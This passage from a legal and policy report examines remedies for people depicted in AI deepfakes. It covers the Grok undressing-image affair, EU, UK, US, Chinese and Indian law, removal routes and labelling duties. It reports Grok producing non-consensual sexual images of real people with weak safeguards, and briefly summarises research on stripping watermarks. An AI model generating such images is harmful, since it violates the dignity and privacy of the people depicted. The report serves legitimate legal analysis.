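An infringement decision would not itself compensate anyone. Article 54 of the DSA lets "recipients of the service" claim compensation for harm caused by a platform's breach, and a Commission finding would help them prove the breach. But a woman with no X account might struggle to show that she was a recipient, even if X showed her deepfake to thousands of people. People affected can also complain to the Digital Services Coordinator, the DSA regulator in their own country, according to IT-Online.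 Complaining is free, but the Commission takes the lead in enforcing the systemic duties of the largest platforms.

When Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the case began, she treated it as undecided. She argues that if the Commission cannot act effectively here, where some of the content is plainly illegal, it will struggle with more disputed risks such as disinformation. The delay is especially hard to defend because X's own reports do not mention Grok.

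### Data protection and criminal investigations

The ICO's investigation could reach further than Ofcom's because data protection law is not limited to platforms, and it covers both X's Irish company and xAI. The Irish authority is examining whether X's Irish company had a lawful basis for using Europeans' data in this way, built in protections from the start and assessed the likely impact. X's Dublin company is much easier to hold to account under the GDPR than Clearview, which had no European office.

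French prosecutors had been investigating X since January 2025 over its algorithms. They widened the case to include Grok's sexual deepfakes, searched the company's Paris offices, and summoned Musk to a voluntary interview in April 2026. He reportedly did not attend. According to a March report in Le Monde, which Vergnolle links to, prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. If proven, that would go well beyond careless design.

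Unlike a regulatory fine, a French criminal trial can lead directly to compensation, because victims may join it as civil parties and claim damages. However, they would have to wait for prosecutors to bring the case to trial, and their claims would depend on the charges the prosecutors chose.

### Private claims against xAI

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleged that Grok had made sexual deepfakes of her, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14, and had continued after she objected. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that X's terms required users to bring their disputes there. If the woman in Madrid has never opened an X account, she has not accepted those terms and would have a better answer to that argument than St. Clair.

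In the same month a woman from South Carolina, suing as Jane Doe, filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California on behalf of herself and other people whose photographs Grok had altered. A class action could make small claims worth bringing, but the court has to agree that the claims have enough in common. xAI could argue that each image raises separate questions about consent, identity and distress. The claimants could reply that they are all challenging the design of a single tool.

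That focus on design also helps them with Section 230. Grok generated the new image and its own account published it, although xAI could argue that the user supplied the photograph and the instruction. In *Bouck v. Meta*, Judge Seeborg treated advertising text written by Meta's software as Meta's own creation, even though scammers had supplied the idea. Grok's contribution was greater because it added the nudity that made the picture harmful.

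Vergnolle also refers to allegations in litigation that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and did not install "industry-standard guardrails". She cites reports that the Grok safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. xAI's internal records would be useful evidence of negligence if they confirm that, though a claimant would still have to show that proper safeguards would have stopped the particular image.

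The Netherlands produced a faster result. In March 2026, about three months after the affair began, an Amsterdam court reportedly ordered xAI to stop making and distributing undressing images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that helps victims of online abuse, brought the case, so no individual victim had to put her name to it or pay for it. An order like this protects everyone in the country from new images, but offers no remedy to people Grok has already depicted undressed.

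There is little evidence that victims have received money. Vergnolle, writing in December, mentions lawsuits but no payments, although a settlement could be confidential. According to Clubic, SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing. SpaceX gave that figure to warn investors, and fines and legal fees could make up much of it.

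### xAI's defence and Washington's objection

Musk mainly argued that users, not Grok, were responsible. He wrote in January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok. The CCDH's figures do not directly contradict him, because the group counted sexualised images of children, including children in swimwear, rather than naked ones. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

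xAI can reasonably put only part of the blame on users. They chose the photographs and typed the requests, but xAI controlled what Grok would produce and published the results itself. The sharp fall in images after 8 January also suggests that xAI could have limited the harm earlier.

Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor X, and the US government has made a similar complaint about European regulation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the €120 million fine of December 2025 an attack on American platforms and the American people. Later that month his department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American companies to censor speech. The five included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, the head of the CCDH. In April 2026 the Justice Department reportedly refused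 to help the French investigation of X, saying that France was using criminal law to regulate speech.

The US government has a serious argument when a foreign regulator presses an American company over political opinions, because the company may change what Americans can read. The argument is weak for intimate deepfakes, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes publishing them a crime in the United States too, and California was among the first to act against xAI. But the DSA's risk duties cover disinformation as well as sexual images, so a dispute over one can easily affect the other. Refusing legal assistance can also hurt victims, because prosecutors may need records that xAI keeps in the United States.

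### Britain's offence of creating an intimate image

Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. Asking someone else to create one is also an offence. The UK Parliament had passed the law in 2025, before the Grok affair, but the government hurried to bring it into force.

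Sharing such an image was already illegal, but the new offence also covers making one, even if the maker never shares it. It does not apply to images that users made in January, before it took effect.

English criminal courts can order a person convicted of making such an image to pay compensation for the harm caused. The police must first identify him and bring him before a court. If he lives in Manila and made the image there, an English court would probably have no jurisdiction over its creation. The offence is most useful to someone whose classmate, colleague or former partner used a foreign tool while in England or Wales.

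Britain has also tightened platforms' duties. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the 48-hour removal deadlines in Britain and the United States with EU law, which sets no fixed deadline.

### The EU ban on undressing systems

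The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It exempts material made with the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The ban was added to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI, and has applied since 2 December 2026. A parallel ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

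A company may not put such a system on the EU market in either of two situations, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains:

- The system is intended to make the prohibited material.
- Its design makes that outcome reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second situation includes general chatbots such as Grok. After January 2026, xAI could hardly argue that prohibited images were unforeseeable, so a dispute would centre on its safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists examples, including training a model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably make prohibited images less likely, but they need not be perfect. The company must also respond when people find ways round them.

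The ban would not have covered many of the images that caused the outcry. Its preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if their intimate parts are not revealed, which seems to exclude pictures of people in ordinary bikinis. English law is wider in one respect, because it can treat a person covered only by underwear as being in an intimate state. A woman whom Grok put in a bikini may feel as violated as one shown nude, but she would have to rely on data protection law or her right to her image.

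The rule for users is narrower. It prohibits using a system to make the banned material, but the AI Act generally does not apply to individuals acting for purely personal, non-professional reasons. The ban may therefore not apply to a man who uses AI to make a nude image of a colleague for his own amusement, though criminal law still might. The ban on companies concerns the EU market, so it probably does not cover an app offered only in the Philippines.

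Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems embedded in very large platforms, which includes Grok on X. National authorities deal with most small nudification sites. Germany's authority is the Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new positions for its AI work, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026).

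The woman in Madrid can complain to an authority or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The AI Act has no compensation scheme, but it leaves national remedies for violations of image, privacy and dignity untouched. Her lawyers could ask a Spanish judge to treat a breach of the ban as evidence that the tool's owner acted unlawfully. That would shift attention from the maker's conduct to the missing safeguards.

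Small operators may ignore the ban. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. When his team uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites, none rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

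The test does not prove that all ten sites broke the law, because the picture showed no real person whose consent was needed. Researchers cannot easily run a better test without risking the harm they are investigating. Mantzarlis suggests a legal safe harbour for tests that use photographs people have donated for the purpose. Many sites just ask users to tick a box confirming consent. That should not be enough under the new rules, because a tool intended for nude images is expected to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, not the uploader's promise.

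Authorities can also pressure the companies these sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites still used services from Cloudflare and Google, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues want the law to require app stores, payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars to check their customers. San Francisco has closed sites with help from registrars, and a European regulator could try the same without having to find owners in Minsk or the British Virgin Islands.

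## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and how platforms handle removal requests

A ban on undressing tools does not remove images that are already online. The quickest remedy for those images is to ask the host to remove them, and the result used to depend heavily on which form the person filled in. Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). They posted 50 AI-generated nude images, then reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

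The experiment was small and covered one platform, but chance is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. The most likely explanation is that a US host that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its safe harbour and owe damages, whereas Section 230 largely protected X if it ignored a privacy complaint. The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives people shown in intimate images some of the same leverage. Its criminal provisions took effect on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare for its removal rules.

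### What the Act makes a crime

Under the Act, a person commits a federal crime by knowingly publishing an intimate deepfake of an adult online if four things are true:

- The person shown did not consent to its publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

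The maximum sentence for publishing an intimate deepfake of an adult is two years in prison. If the deepfake shows a minor, prosecutors instead have to prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire, and the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish an intimate deepfake is also a crime. Parallel offences cover real images.

Several kinds of clone fall outside the Act. Someone who makes an intimate deepfake but does not share it commits no offence under the Act, though they would in England. The criminal provisions cover a deepfake only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from a genuine image, so Anthony Rotondo, whom an Australian court penalised for videos that one victim called clearly fake, might have had a defence in the United States. Neither the criminal provisions nor the removal rules cover cloned voices, fake endorsements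 or pictures of people in ordinary bikinis. The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a separate notice system for some of these.

### What a removal request has to contain

The removal rules apply to "covered platforms", which are websites and apps that serve the public and either primarily provide a forum for users' content or regularly publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. The Act excludes email, broadband providers and most sites that mainly publish material their operators choose, such as a newspaper site with a comments section.

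The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these rules. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told companies in the *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* that the Act could cover messaging and gaming services as well as social media. The law firm ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) notes that Congress did not define "primarily", so collaboration tools and hosting services may also have to comply.

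A request has to be in writing and include:

1. A physical or electronic signature.
2. Enough information for the platform to find the image.
3. A short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform decide.
4. Contact details.

The person shown can send the request or authorise someone else to send it. The Act does not require a police report, a court order or an identity document. Ferguson also reminded companies that the person does not need an account with the platform, and advised them to give each request a tracking number.

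The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. What makes a request valid is less clear. One reading, which ZwillGen considers reasonable, is that a request is valid if it contains all four items, whether or not the platform can verify it. Another is that the platform must also judge whether the image is non-consensual. The second reading protects people who post lawful images, but a moderator would have to decide within two days whether someone consented, withdrew consent, or agreed to a narrower use.

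Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The FTC tells platforms that they must find the copies and that victims do not have to report them, though a platform might argue that a copy is not "known" until somebody points it out.

Even on that reading, the duty is narrower than the one the Frankfurt court imposed on Meta in Eckart von Hirschhausen's case. That duty extended to cropped and recoloured versions, not just identical copies. The Act also does not expressly require a platform to block the same image if someone uploads it again later. Ferguson only recommended that platforms consider technology that would do this.

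### Whether the Act works for someone abroad

A woman in Madrid can use the Act against a US platform, because it lets any "identifiable individual" request removal, regardless of citizenship or residence. The Act requires the platform to "remove" the image and does not mention geo-blocking as an alternative, so a successful request should take the image down for viewers in Spain too. The Act may therefore help her sooner than a Spanish court judgment would.

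It is less clear whether the Act applies to foreign platforms. Its definition of a covered platform does not limit where the company is based, but American courts usually presume that a statute does not regulate conduct abroad. The Act gives the FTC the same jurisdiction it has under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which covers practices involving foreign commerce if they are likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States or involve important conduct there.

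On that basis, a forum in Manila that ignores a request from a woman in Ohio may be breaking the Act, because the injury occurs in the United States. If the forum ignores the woman in Madrid, neither the injury nor the conduct clearly occurs in the United States. If a California platform ignores her, the conduct probably does, since its staff probably made the decision in California. Techwalla's *Take It Down Act nude image removal*, a consumer guide, notes that public guidance has not addressed platforms operated outside the United States. Even where the law applies, the FTC would need a foreign court's help to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

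### Why the victim cannot sue under the Act

If a platform misses the deadline, the Act treats this as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, which only the FTC can enforce. American courts let individuals sue under a federal statute only if Congress meant them to, and Congress gave no sign of that here. It took the Act's definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute that lets people sue over the disclosure of real intimate images, so it had an example of a right to sue but did not include one in the Act.

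The woman in Madrid has no claim under the criminal provisions either, but she may receive money through a prosecution. A judge who sentences someone for publishing an intimate image must order him to pay restitution for the victim's losses, which can include psychological treatment and lost income. American prosecutors would first have to find the maker and bring him to trial.

### What the FTC has done since May 2026

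The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms. A person can report up to five images on the same platform at a time, without having to give personal details. Someone else can file the report with the victim's permission. The FTC cannot remove images itself, so a complaint helps the victim only if it leads the platform to act.

Shortly before the deadline, Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The FTC then sent warning letters to 12 companies offering nudification tools, because they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC told them to comply immediately but stated that the letters were not a formal finding that the companies had broken the law.

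Those letters extend the Act beyond hosts to tool operators, some of whom may contest that. A site with a public gallery of its users' creations plainly makes intimate deepfakes available, but the operator of an app that shows each picture only to the user who requested it could argue that its platform has nothing for a victim to find or report.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If the FTC counted each ignored request as one violation, a platform that ignored a hundred could owe about $5.3 million. Meta could easily pay that, but a small forum could not. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline. By early December, the FTC appeared to have announced no penalty under the Act and published no count of complaints. The major platforms do not seem to have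 published figures for requests under the Act either, so outsiders cannot tell how often they meet the 48-hour limit.

No one appears to have repeated the Michigan experiment since enforcement began. Researchers could post test images again and compare how X responds to requests under the Act and to copyright notices. That would show whether the threat of a fine has changed X's behaviour.

### Prosecutions and domain seizures

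James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone, and harassed his victims with calls, messages and online posts. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that he created more than 700 images of real and animated people and posted them to a site devoted to child sexual abuse.

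In September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years. The sentence is a poor guide to what someone would receive for publishing a deepfake alone, because he had also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act's maximum is two or three years for each offence.

By July, federal prosecutors had won three cases involving nudified or other manipulated images, according to a Court Watch report summarised in Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Each defendant had targeted several women. Court Watch questioned how well the Act would work against a former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images of one person. Prosecutors have limited time, and such a case may seem minor to people other than the woman pictured.

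The Act has had its most international use against websites. In June 2026 American authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, including heads of state and first ladies of several countries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes how three countries took part:

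1. Italian police told American investigators about the site.
2. The Americans gathered evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime.
3. A federal judge agreed that there was probable cause to suspect crimes under the Act and issued a warrant to seize both domains.
4. French police arrested a suspect in Nice on French charges and seized cryptocurrency.

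The operation avoided most of the obstacles a private claimant faces, such as serving papers abroad or asking France to recognise an American judgment. The company that runs the .com registry is based in Virginia, so an American warrant can disable a .com site wherever its owner lives. A site with a Russian or Tongan domain would have been harder to close. American and French authorities worked together again in October, seizing two domains and arresting a suspected administrator in northern France, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026). That site sold hacked intimate images, including images of children, rather than deepfakes.

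In September, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg used state law to seize 12 websites hosting deepfakes of about 1,200 people. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that he told victims his office could act "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan". Almost every website is, so he was claiming much broader jurisdiction than American civil courts do. His office is unlikely to have the staff to act on complaints from around the world, but it might take an interest in an organised group of foreign victims.

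After a seizure, users may move to another site. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) states its main finding in its title, but it came out in February, before these seizures and before the removal rules took effect, so it could not measure the results of either. The operators of a forum devoted to intimate deepfakes want the images online, so a better request form or a shorter deadline will make no difference to them.

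### Other ways to request removal

Depending on the clone, the woman in Madrid may be able to use other options besides the Act, including the DMCA (the US copyright statute of 1998), the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the image-matching service StopNCII, or a platform's own tools for finding clones.

| Route | Who can use it | What they have to provide | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Anyone shown in an intimate image | Signature, location of the image, good-faith statement, contact details | US platforms, and possibly foreign ones with American users |
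| DMCA notice | The owner of a copyright that the clone infringes | Much the same, plus a sworn statement of authority | Hosts that want the US copyright safe harbour |
| DSA notice | Anyone | Exact location, reasons, good-faith statement, usually a name and email address | Hosts that serve people in the EU |
| StopNCII | Adults shown in an intimate image | A copy of the image, which stays on their device | Participating platforms worldwide |
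| YouTube's likeness detection | Creators whom YouTube admits | Government identity document and a short selfie video | YouTube |

#### Copyright notices

A copyright notice helps a cloned person only if the clone copies something she owns. The photographer normally owns the copyright in a photograph, so she can send a notice if someone altered her selfies to make the clone. If a friend took the pictures, the friend would have to send the notice or transfer the rights to her. If a model trained on many photographs of her face generated a new scene, it may be hard to show that the video copies any one of them. A voice clone that reads new words usually infringes no copyright, as the actors who sued Lovo found.

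She can send a notice regardless of her nationality, because the United States protects foreign photographs under an international copyright treaty. She does not have to register the photographs first. She must state under penalty of perjury that she is the owner or acts for the owner. Hosts often forward notices to the uploader, which could reveal her address to the maker, so she may prefer to have a lawyer or agent sign.

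The maker can answer with a counter-notice swearing that the host removed the material by mistake. The host then restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless she sues. But a counter-notice must include his name and address, and if he lives outside the United States, he must accept the jurisdiction of a federal court where the host can be found. Sending one would therefore make an anonymous maker in Manila easier to sue. The DMCA also lets her ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify him without first filing a lawsuit.

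#### Notices and trusted flaggers in the EU

A DSA notice is the broadest of these routes because it can cover any content that is illegal under EU law or the law of a member state, including a fake endorsement or a cloned voice as well as an intimate deepfake. The person has to explain why the content is illegal, and the host must decide promptly and objectively and tell her the result. If the host refuses to remove the content, she can complain to it free of charge, then take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whose decision does not bind the host.

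A trusted flagger can improve a victim's chances of getting content removed. National regulators give this status to organisations with expertise in recognising illegal content, and platforms must handle their notices first. Germany's regulator gave it to HateAid, the group that supported Renate Künast's lawsuit against Meta. A trusted flagger cannot order removal, but it knows how to write a notice that is hard for a platform to reject.

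The EU's Digital Services Act applies to any host that offers its service in the EU, wherever the company is based. But a notice under the Act relies on European law, so the host might hide the reported video only from users in Europe. A victim of an intimate deepfake on an American platform should also send a request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

#### Image matching

StopNCII, which the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline runs, can stop an image from spreading without a separate request to each platform. The person selects the image on their own phone or computer, and the service makes a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and shares only that. The FTC explains that participating platforms then scan for matches and block the image. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a separate American service that does the same for images of minors.

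The service relies on agreements with companies rather than on any country's law, so it works equally well for someone in Madrid or Manila. It can also act before anyone has posted the image, which helps a person threatened by the image's maker. However, the victim needs a copy of the image, and she may know about it only from a colleague's description. Each newly generated deepfake needs its own fingerprint, and heavy editing can prevent a match. Forums that welcome such images have no reason to take part.

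#### Likeness tools

A likeness tool searches for a person's face in videos she has never seen, unlike image matching, which searches for a known picture. YouTube began offering a likeness tool in October 2025 to creators who earn money on its site. A creator proves her identity with a government document and a selfie video, and YouTube shows her videos in which her face may have been altered or generated. She can then ask YouTube to remove them under its privacy rules.

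Hirschhausen could have used such a tool to find new versions of the weight-loss advertisement instead of searching for them himself. At launch, the tool could not help the accountant in Madrid, who has no channel, and it detected only faces, not cloned voices. Anyone can send YouTube an ordinary privacy complaint about a realistic clone of their face or voice, but they have to find the video first.

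YouTube decides removal requests under its own policy. It considers whether the video is realistic, whether it is parody, and whether it shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as endorsing a product. The same rules apply to users in every country, but users have no legal right to a particular result.

### False requests and the missing counter-notice

Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act argue that people will use it to remove lawful images. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an image up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes the image in good faith and the unlawful publication was apparent. The Act gives uploaders no counter-notice process and sets no penalty for false requests. The DMCA has both safeguards, and people still misuse it to remove criticism.

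People could misuse the Act to remove lawful images. A politician could demand the removal of a newspaper's photograph of a nude protest, or a former partner could claim to represent an adult performer and ask for the performer's consensual videos to be taken down. A small platform with 48 hours to respond and no lawyer on duty will probably comply. Donald Trump gave critics a further reason to worry when he told Congress in March 2025, before signing the Act, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

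Victims' groups disagree about the risk. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigned for years to make publishing such images a federal crime, welcomed the criminal provisions but warned that the removal system was open to misuse and could disappoint victims. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which lobbied for the Act and briefed the FTC on enforcing it, takes a much more favourable view. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* welcomed the first domain seizures.

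The best argument for the Act's short deadline is cases like that of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate made nude deepfakes of her in 2023. Snapchat did not remove them for months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz, the Act's sponsor, intervened. Victims without a senator's help need an enforceable deadline. The Act covers a narrow class of images, so platforms should be able to reject requests about articles or ordinary photographs easily. India's two-hour limit, by comparison, also covers impersonation.

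These points justify fast removal, but not denying the uploader any way to contest it afterwards. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and let him appeal while the image stayed down. Copying the DMCA's counter-notice would be a mistake, because an abuser could then force a victim to choose between suing him and seeing the image restored. The DSA is a better model. It requires the host to give the uploader reasons and consider his complaint, but not to restore anything automatically. It also requires platforms to suspend the complaints of people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices.

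## Labelling laws for synthetic media in the EU, China and India

A removal request helps only after someone has found a clone. Labelling laws apply earlier, requiring the companies that run AI tools, and some of the people who use them, to disclose that a picture, video or recording is artificial. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 71 new laws, proposals and policies on false or harmful online information worldwide in 2025, up from 11 in 2016. It classifies rules on the origin of content separately from rules that give victims rights, and the difference matters to the woman in Madrid.

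### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU divides labelling duties between companies that provide generative AI systems and people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Professional users who make a deepfake must also tell the audience that it is artificial, no later than when people first see or hear it. A hidden mark does not satisfy this second duty, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure unaided.

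Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in July gave generative tools already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm.

If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, its maker must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The non-binding guidelines interpret "evidently" strictly. A doctored picture that mocks a politician's policies qualifies, but a picture of celebrities doing something they never did qualifies only if it has a satirical or similar purpose.

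Under the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, companies normally add two marks to pictures, video and audio. One is digitally signed metadata, information stored in the file alongside the content. The other is a watermark, a pattern embedded in the picture or sound that people cannot perceive. Publishers who sign the code use an "AI" icon or an equivalent label, and a deepfake recording has to open with a short spoken notice, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026).

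By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Grok's developer, xAI, was not on the list. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey Article 50 and show by other means that it does.

The article leaves out two parties who matter a great deal to a cloned person. The first is the private individual who makes the deepfake. The European Commission lists deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media among the uses outside the Act. A draft was reportedly stricter and denied the exemption to someone who publicly posted a deepfake of a mayor. The man in Manila who cloned the accountant therefore does not have to label the deepfake, unless he regularly earns money from such videos.

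A platform that only hosts other people's content has no duty under Article 50. The guidelines strongly encourage it to preserve marks, but removing them does not breach the article. The Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks.

### China's visible and hidden labels

China's deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, cover services that generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Operators must verify users' identities and remind users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice. A second set of rules, in force since 1 September 2025, sets out how to label the output.

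A tool operator must add a visible or audible label where the content could mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label records that the content is artificial, the operator's name or code, and a reference number for the item. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the operator must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months.

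Platforms then have to check what users upload:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other signs of AI generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

In China, users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and the rules contain no exemption like the EU's for private people. They also forbid maliciously removing or forging a label, or supplying tools for doing so. DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026) calls this arguably the most comprehensive labelling regime in the world, and contrasts China's emphasis on public order with Europe's on individual rights.

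### India's labelling duty

India introduced its labelling duty in the February 2026 amendment that also shortened its removal deadlines. The duty covers audio and visual material that seems real and shows a person or event in a way that people would probably take as genuine. It doesn't cover routine editing, such as colour correction.

In India, a company that offers a tool for making synthetic media must label that media prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the tool. The government dropped an earlier proposal that the label fill at least a tenth of the picture. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and display a label if the content is synthetic.

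Besides labelling, the rules require tool operators to take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material, including intimate deepfakes and deceptive portrayals of a real person's words or conduct. Operators must also warn users that a violation can lead to the disclosure of their identity to the victim, in accordance with the law. Disclosure may help a victim who knows only a username more than a label would.

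### A labelled clone of the accountant

Suppose the video shows the woman in Madrid drunk at her desk and carries a clear "AI" icon from the first frame. Her colleagues would know that she had not been drunk at work, but she never agreed to appear in the video.

A label does not make the video lawful in any of the three systems. The European Commission states that publishers must still respect personality rights, and that a label should not influence a host's decision on whether reported content is illegal. In Spain she could rely on a 1982 statute that protects honour, privacy and image. According to DLA Piper, it entitles her to have the infringement stopped, receive compensation for moral harm and have the judgment published. A Spanish government draft would expressly cover AI clones and make clear that sharing a picture on social media does not permit others to reuse it elsewhere, a rule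 that fits her case.

The label would weaken a defamation claim, but not her claim over the use of her image.

Now suppose the video has no label:

| | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where she can complain** | A national authority responsible for the AI Act | The tool operator, the platform or the internet regulator | The platform's grievance officer, then a government appeal committee |
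| **What the company risks** | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Warnings, fines or suspension of its service | Loss of its safe harbour |
| **What she receives for the missing label** | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Nothing directly, but she may be able to sue the host over the clone |
| **Whether the law reaches a foreign tool** | Yes, if its owner offers it in the EU or can foresee use of its output there | Only if it serves users in mainland China | Probably, if it serves users in India |

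Any fine goes to the state. To win damages in Europe, she would have to persuade a national court that a breach of Article 50 also wrongs her. The company would answer that the article protects viewers from deception, not the person shown. She could reply that the Commission's guidelines include impersonation among the risks the rules address, and human dignity among the values they uphold. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court seems to have decided between them.

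For a person whose likeness has been cloned, a missing label is more likely to help as supporting evidence, as it did for Manfred Lehmann in Berlin. In China, as in Germany, the person's main claim would be over the use of their likeness.

India connects labelling to private lawsuits more directly. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled clones can lose its safe harbour, and the person shown can then try to hold it liable for the clone itself. That person would still need a legal right on which to base the claim, and Indian courts have mostly enforced personality rights for celebrities.

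The maker's app in Manila is a borderline case under EU law. Article 50 covers foreign tool operators that offer their service in the EU or whose output people use there. But the European Commission considers that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use there should not be enough on its own. If the app is sold only in the Philippines, one video that ends up in Madrid probably would not bring it under the rule. A Philippine advertising agency that used her face in an advertisement for Spain would have to label the advertisement, because the agency chose to reach a European audience.

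### Whether the marks survive

A mark helps a person whose likeness has been cloned only if it is still there when she finds the video. Mondaq notes that copying, reformatting or re-uploading a file can remove its metadata, which makes metadata a weaker mark than a watermark. The European Commission's code says that, for most content, no single technique meets the legal standard, so it calls for a watermark as well as metadata.

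In October 2025, The Washington Post tested how eight social platforms handled metadata by uploading a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, which carried a standard marker of its origin. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. The test used one video and took place ten months before Article 50 applied, so the platforms may do better now. But Article 50 still relies on encouragement, not a legal requirement, to get platforms to pass this information on to viewers.

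Watermarks survive ordinary handling better, but a determined person with a suitable AI image model can remove many of them, including those added by other AI systems. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2024) added random noise to watermarked images and then used AI models to rebuild them. The method defeated four kinds of watermark hidden in the pixels while keeping the images in good condition. Watermarks that alter a picture's composition were harder to remove.

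The code requires its signatories to test their marks against deliberate attacks, screenshots, compression, cropping and filming from a screen. But it does not specify what share of marks must survive, and until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can rely on their own documented tests. Outsiders therefore have little basis for comparing one company's marks with another's.

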